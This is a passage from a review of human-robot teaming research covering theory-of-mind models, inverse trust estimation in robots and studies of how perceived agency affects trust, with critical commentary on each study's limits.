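Hiatt and Trafton, in *A Cognitive Model of Theory of Mind* (2010), began with how children develop this ability. In a standard test, a child sees someone put a marble in one box and leave the room, after which another person moves it to a second box. Young children usually say that the first person will think the marble is in the second box, because the children themselves know it is there. The NRL model made the same mistake at first. As it "aged", it learned to base its answer on what the other person had seen instead of on its own knowledge. Later it learned to simulate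 what that person would do as a result. The model's results were consistent with data from children, but Hiatt and Trafton said they would need more data to distinguish the model from other explanations.

Hiatt, Harrison and Trafton, in *Accommodating Human Variability in Human-Robot Teams through Theory of Mind* (2011), applied the idea to adults who behave unexpectedly. Suppose a robot and a person have orders to patrol the south area next. New orders then send them west, but the person heads south anyway. The robot runs several simulations of the person's thinking, each with a different possible belief, and looks for one in which the person would go south. It finds that someone who remembered only the old orders would do so, and it reminds the person that the orders have changed. The method can also account for someone who has the right information but reasons differently from it.

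The researchers compared this robot with two others. One pointed out every difference between what the person did and what it had expected. The other followed along without comment. Thirty-five participants watched videos of an actor working with each robot in a patrol and an office, with two unexpected actions in each setting. They ranked the robots against each other and rated each one for intelligence and naturalness. Trafton and colleagues later gave these averages:

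| Robot | Intelligence rank (3 is best) | Naturalness rank (3 is best) | Intelligence rating (out of 7) | Naturalness rating (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulates the person's thinking | 2.83 | 2.64 | 6.24 | 5.67 |
| Points out every difference | 2.03 | 2.01 | 5.00 | 4.64 |
| Follows without comment | 1.14 | 1.34 | 2.81 | 3.28 |

Viewers clearly preferred the robot that simulated its teammate, and all the differences between the robots' ratings were statistically significant. But the biggest gap was between the silent robot and the one that only pointed out differences, so much of the benefit may have come from saying something at all. The participants judged scripted videos, so the study did not measure whether the robot would help a real team make fewer mistakes.

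*Using Theory of Mind and Transparency for collaboration with social robots* (2025) reports a less encouraging result. In its experiment, 98 participants solved a task with a robot that either corrected their false beliefs or followed their incorrect instructions. The two groups did not differ in how much they trusted the robot or how warm or competent they found it. Each participant met only one version, whereas the NRL viewers saw all three and could compare them. Being corrected in person may also feel different from watching a robot correct an actor.

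### How much the models can predict

Trafton and colleagues argued that nobody can test a cognitive architecture as a whole. ACT-R/E is in effect a programming language that could reproduce any data a computer can generate. They proposed testing its components separately against human data, then testing models that combine several of them. They also looked at whether the models could do new things, work in different situations and explain behavior with few mechanisms.

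This is a reasonable way to build up evidence, but it depends heavily on the choice of tests. A model can have a high R² and still fail in one condition. Altmann and Trafton (2015), in *Brief Lags in Interrupted Sequential Performance*, developed a stricter check using data from 150 people who repeated a seven-step task with frequent interruptions. They fitted their model to each person separately and looked for conditions in which it was consistently wrong. If the model missed an experimental effect, they had grounds to reject it.

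Even a model that passes such a test may not predict what a sailor will do under stress. The NRL studies did not reproduce the danger, noise and exhaustion of a shipboard fire. Other researchers have used ACT-R to model fatigue, so it can represent some of these effects. But researchers would still have to add them to a model of the sailor's job and test it with people doing that job.

Another obstacle is that researchers must build each model by hand. The patrol robot could recognize that its teammate had forgotten an order because the researchers had given it the relevant rules and beliefs. If the teammate had gone south to help an injured colleague, a robot whose model did not include that possibility might have given an unnecessary reminder.

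Researchers elsewhere have since automated parts of this work. Kolb, Ravichandar and Chernova (2021), in *Predicting Individual Human Performance in Human-Robot Teaming*, used short cognitive tests to measure how people differ in the abilities that such teams need. Favier, Shekhar and Alami (2023) extended a planning program so that a robot could anticipate when a person would form a false belief and plan around it, though a developer still has to describe the task.

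Machine learning can further reduce the work of building models by hand. Ghahremani, Niknam and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Eye-Tracking Dynamics for Predicting Human Error in Virtual Reality*, trained personalized neural networks to predict errors from eye movements. Ratwani and Trafton based their measures on a theory of memory, while a neural network can learn from recordings which patterns matter. But it needs a lot of data from each person, and predicting that someone is about to make a mistake doesn't explain why. The prediction may be enough for a warning, but to remind a guard that the orders have changed, a robot also has to work out what the guard has forgotten.

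## Estimating and explaining trust in robots, 2014 to 2026

From 2014, Aha worked with Michael Floyd and Michael Drinkwater of Knexus Research, a company in Springfield, Virginia, on how a robot could tell whether a teammate was willing to depend on it. They called their solution an inverse trust estimate. It estimated how far a person trusted the robot, whereas earlier measures usually calculated how far a machine should trust others.

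### Keeping score of an operator's trust

In *Adapting Autonomous Behavior Using an Inverse Trust Estimation*, Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha had the robot judge an operator's trust from what the operator did. Asking would be simpler, but they pointed out that operators in a military operation may have no time or attention to spare for questions.

An earlier score, by Kaniarasu and colleagues, counted how often operators warned a robot or took control of it. It agreed closely with the operators' answers to trust surveys, but it took no account of anything that might increase their trust. Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha (2014), in *Case-Based Behavior Adaptation Using an Inverse Trust Metric*, added credit for success:

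Trust = sum of (w × c)

Here c is 1 for each command the robot completes and -1 for each command it fails or the operator interrupts. The weight w, between 0 and 1, reflects how much the command matters. Interrupting the robot because it was slow would probably weigh less than interrupting it because it had injured someone.

The robot starts a new score whenever it changes its behavior. If the score reaches +5, the robot treats the behavior as trusted and keeps it. If the score falls to -5, the robot tries another behavior. For example, if every weight is 1, three completed commands bring the score to +3. If the operator then interrupts the fourth command, the score drops to +2. Three more completions bring it to +5, so the robot keeps the behavior.

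The researchers chose these thresholds to allow for some ups and downs while still reaching a decision quickly. However, the threshold for trust is fairly easy to reach. If every weight is 1 and each command has a 60% chance of success, the score has about an 88% chance of reaching +5 before -5. A robot that fails or annoys its operator on two commands out of five will therefore usually classify the operator as trusting it.

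The score can also differ from the operator's actual trust. An operator may interrupt a robot because their own goal has changed, though Floyd and colleagues assumed this would be rare. The opposite error seems more likely in the Navy's intended use, where one person supervises several vehicles. A supervisor looking at another screen will let a bad run finish, and the robot will count it as a success.

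### Finding a behavior the operator accepts

The researchers tested the method in a simulated city, where a wheeled vehicle drove repeatedly between the same two places. The vehicle could choose from 20 speeds, from 0.5 to 10 meters per second, and 20 distances to keep from obstacles, from 0.1 to 2 meters, for a total of 400 combinations.

The three operators were also computer programs. Each had an expected trip time of no more than 15 seconds and stopped the vehicle if it got stuck. The speed-focused operator had a 95% chance of interrupting a late run and a 5% chance of interrupting after a collision. The safety-focused operator had the opposite priorities, and the balanced operator had a 95% chance of interrupting in either case.

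In the first version, the vehicle started with a random combination. Whenever the score fell to -5, the vehicle recorded how long that combination had lasted. It then went back to the longest-lasting combination so far and looked for an untested one that required as few changes to it as possible.

With the speed-focused operator, the first combination was good enough in 64% of trials. But the average over all 500 trials was 20.3 combinations, so the trials that did need a change must have averaged about 55. Each rejected combination takes at least five failed or interrupted commands, so those trials would average more than 250 such commands. Floyd and colleagues thought it unlikely that a person would keep using the robot for that long.

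To shorten the search, they used case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by reusing the solution to the most similar stored problem. Each stored case listed the combinations that an operator had rejected, how long each had lasted, and the one that finally worked. Suppose the vehicle has just abandoned a slow speed after a minute. It looks for a case in which an operator rejected nearly the same combination after about the same time, then switches directly to the combination that worked in that case. It returns to the original search only if no stored case helps.

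| Simulated operator | Average combinations tried without stored cases | Average with stored cases | Cases stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-focused | 20.3 | 1.6 | 24 |
| Safety-focused | 2.8 | 1.3 | 18 |
| Balanced | 27.0 | 1.8 | 33 |
| One of the three, chosen at random | 14.6 | 1.6 | 33 |

All four reductions were statistically significant. The last row is the closest to working on a crew, because the robot had to serve several operators without being told which one was operating it. Both versions settled on similar speeds and distances, so the stored cases made the search faster without changing its result.

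These averages obscure differences between trials. The robot began with no cases, and the trials that produced new ones still needed long searches. On a ship, the first few sailors would have to put up with a badly behaved robot so that later ones could have a good one. Floyd and colleagues suggested supplying some cases in advance. The robot also met the same simulated operators repeatedly, and it might have to search again for a person with other preferences.

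The simulation showed why designers can't always choose the right settings beforehand. A distance of 0.9 meters never satisfied the speed-focused or balanced operator, although 0.8 and 1.0 meters could. At 0.9 meters, the planned route went through a narrow gap between two objects, so the vehicle had to slow down. At 1.0 meters, it took a slightly longer but easier way around.

### Explaining why the robot changed

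An interruption alone didn't show whether the robot had been too slow or too careless. In *Improving Trust-Guided Behavior Adaptation Using Operator Feedback* (2015), Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha had the robot also learn from explicit feedback. In *Incorporating Transparency During Trust-Guided Behavior Adaptation* (2016), Floyd and Aha used that feedback to let the robot explain why it had changed its behavior, drawing on 25 stored cases from operators who cared about either speed or detection.

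Floyd and Aha (2017) extended the work with a robot that built short explanations from information already in its stored cases, so it didn't need to collect or learn anything more. In simulation, the explanations closely matched the operator's assessment of the robot's behavior.

Explanations could help an operator correct a problem that the score would not show. For example, if a robot reports that it is driving closer to obstacles because the operator stopped it for being slow, the operator learns of a risk they never asked for and can object. But comparison with a simulated operator's assessment tests only accuracy. An experiment with people would be needed to test whether a sailor would understand the explanation and rely on the robot more sensibly after hearing it.

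### Raising trust or calibrating it

The main objection to the method is that it tries to increase trust whether or not the robot is trustworthy. With the speed-focused operator, the vehicle settled on speeds of 3.5 to 10 meters per second and sometimes kept only 0.1 meters from obstacles, the smallest distance available. A vehicle that hit something on every run but always arrived on time would complete 95% of its commands and would almost certainly reach +5. The operator would have taught it to accept collisions in a simulated city that contained people and traffic cones.

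Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha warned in *Trust-Guided Behavior Adaptation Using Case-Based Reasoning* that a team that doesn't trust a robot may underuse it or stop using it, even when the team needs the robot's abilities to meet its goals or reduce risk. This is a serious concern when the alternative is to send a sailor into a burning compartment. Raising an operator's trust brings it closer to the robot's actual ability if the operator underestimates the robot, but makes the error bigger if the operator already overestimates it.

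In their first paper, Floyd and colleagues acknowledged that the estimate assumed too little trust, and proposed a test for too much. The robot would occasionally misbehave on purpose, and if the operator didn't interrupt, it would tell them they were trusting it too much.

Deliberate misbehavior might be acceptable in training but would be hard to justify at a fire. The proposal's more basic problem is that the robot has learned what counts as trustworthy from the operator's reactions, so it can't use those reactions to discover that the operator's standards are too low. It needs an independent standard, such as a limit on collisions that no operator can relax.

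In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) argue for sufficient trust rather than as much as possible, an approach they call "trust satisficing". The trust a team needs depends on the task and can change during a mission. When trust falls short, the robot can try to build it, or a person can take more control so that the task requires less trust. When the robot is poorly suited to the task, it should warn its teammates and lower their trust in it.

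They say, for example, that an unreliable drone near civilians should hand control back to a person. A slow rover mapping an empty building could be left to work alone. The +5 threshold in the NRL work was also a standard of sufficient trust, but it did not vary with the vehicle's task or with who was in its path.

Webb and Hunt propose that each robot keep a running estimate of how much others trust it. This resembles the inverse trust estimate but uses more kinds of evidence, including how often people give the robot tasks, how closely they watch it and how near they stand to it. This could help when a supervisor isn't watching, because close monitoring and neglect would no longer produce the same score.

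Their framework is mostly a proposal, but they have tested one possible measure with people. Twenty-two participants each searched a space of about 200 square meters with two robots. Changes in a participant's trust correlated with how closely their movements matched those of the robot they used most. In one condition, the researchers cut off communication with the robots. "If that was a real gas leak, I'd be dead," one participant said. Participants rated their trust in surveys before and after the task, so the study didn't establish whether anyone trusted the robots the right amount.

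### Robots that follow social rules

An interruption may show that an operator's trust has fallen, but it reveals little about why people trust a robot in the first place. Trafton and several colleagues studied perceived agency as a possible explanation. Perceived agency is the degree to which an observer thinks an entity's own thoughts and feelings drive its actions.

Trafton's group started from a 2004 study in which people used a flight simulator with a computer that was either patient or impatient and interrupting. Parasuraman and Miller concluded from it that "good automation etiquette can compensate for low automation reliability". Trafton's group saw etiquette as one kind of social norm, and expected that a robot that followed norms would seem to have more agency and that people would therefore trust it more.

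In *Perceived Agency Changes Performance and Moral Trust in Robots* (2022), Frazier, McCurry and colleagues recruited 160 people online and analyzed the answers of 122. Each person watched a 30-second video of a humanoid robot on wheels. One group saw the robot join the end of a line or stand at a polite distance in an elevator. The other group saw it cut into the line or crowd another passenger.

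Participants then rated the robot's agency, for example whether it had acted intentionally and was aware of what it was doing. A 20-item questionnaire measured two kinds of trust on a scale from 0 to 7: performance trust, the belief that a robot is reliable and competent, and moral trust, the belief that it is honest, ethical and well-meaning.

| Average rating | Robot followed the norm | Robot broke the norm |
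|---|---|---|
| Acted intentionally (1 to 7) | 6.14 | 5.41 |
| Was aware of its behavior (1 to 7) | 5.83 | 4.88 |
| Performance trust (0 to 7) | 5.71 | 4.61 |
| Moral trust (0 to 7) | 5.07 | 3.25 |

All the differences in the table were statistically significant. Moral trust fell more than performance trust, as one might expect when a robot is rude. But people also rated the rude robot as less reliable and less competent, although its manners had no obvious bearing on its ability to do a job.

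It is less obvious why a robot that breaks a rule should seem less intentional. Frazier and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that suggested the opposite, in which people attributed more of a mind to a robot when it cheated at rock-paper-scissors. Perhaps people see cheating to win a game as deliberate but rolling into the middle of a line as a malfunction. Viewers who thought the robot was malfunctioning would have had good reason to rate both its awareness and its competence lower.

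The researchers then combined the two groups and compared each person's rating of agency with their trust. The correlation was .34 for performance trust and .24 for moral trust, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in perceived agency would account for about 12% of the variation in performance trust and 6% in moral trust.

Frazier and colleagues concluded that people are willing to trust a robot more as its perceived agency increases. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because the videos varied the robot's manners rather than its agency directly. Good manners could have raised the ratings of agency and trust separately, which would make the two rise together even if neither affected the other.

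Manners probably don't explain the whole correlation. Judging by the published averages, the gap between the two groups alone would produce a correlation of only about .1. That leaves much of the link with performance trust unexplained, but less of the link with moral trust. The rest could arise because some people give high ratings to everything, or because people who think a robot is competent infer that it knows what it is doing.

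The researchers also suggested that people who already like robots may see more agency in them. *Perceived Agency Changes Trust in Robots*, a master's thesis by Frazier (2022), reported a second experiment that looked at negative attitudes toward robots. It repeated the earlier findings, and these attitudes did not affect participants' trust.

### Whether perceived agency causes trust

To find out whether agency itself matters, researchers have to vary it while keeping the robot's behavior the same. Oudah, Makovi and colleagues came closer to doing this in *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust* (2024). They measured trust with a game in which a participant decides how much money to send to a bot. The amount triples, and the bot chooses how much to return, so a participant who expects nothing back should keep the money.

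In an experiment with 730 people, participants sent more money to bots whose pictures suggested more agency. Because the pictures could have differed in other ways, such as attractiveness, the researchers ran another experiment with 150 new participants and described the bot as either able or unable to plan its actions and control itself. People sent more to the bot when it was described as having these abilities, whether or not the description also said it could feel pain.

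This is much better evidence of a causal effect than a correlation would be. But the ability to plan is a form of competence as well as a sign of a mind, so a person who reads that a bot can't plan has a practical reason to expect less from it, without considering whether it has a mind. Sending money once to a stranger's bot is also very different from following a robot into a smoke-filled passage.

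*Agency Effects on Robot Trust in Different Age Groups* (2024) reports a smaller, contrary result. Researchers primed participants to think of a robot as more or less autonomous and found no difference in trust. They described the findings as preliminary, and participants' ages may have confounded the comparison.

The two results may not conflict. Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues (2025) distinguish autonomy, a technical property of the robot, from agency, which people attribute to it when they sense that it has a mind of its own. A participant can believe that a robot works without a remote control and still think of it as a machine following a program. In that case, the priming would have changed the participant's beliefs about how the robot was controlled, but not how much agency they attributed to it.

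Studies that measure agency in different ways are hard to compare. Frazier and colleagues called for more work on measurement, and in 2024 Trafton and his colleagues published a Perceived Agency scale. With a common scale, researchers can check whether a description or a video changed perceived agency before asking whether it changed trust. The group returned to the link between agency and trust in a 2025 journal article, *The Relationship Between Perceived Agency and Trust in Robots*.

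In their 2022 paper, Frazier and colleagues advised putting more emphasis on robots with high perceived agency in places such as hospitals and the military, to build trust. Frazier was more cautious in a thesis the same year, warning that signs of agency may not reflect competence or ethics. The thesis urged designers to consider what happens when a robot seems to have a lot of agency but can do very little. If perceived agency does increase trust, a capable robot with few signs of agency could be trusted too little and go unused.

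The more cautious advice fits a ship better, because a robot's good manners or calm face can hide a broken sensor. A crew also needs to know what the robot can do under the conditions it will face. The csauthors.net bibliography *J. Gregory Trafton* lists a relevant 2025 article that tested how stable commercial four-legged robots are and how well they perform in non-inertial environments, meaning surroundings that speed up, slow down or tilt, as a ship does in rough seas.
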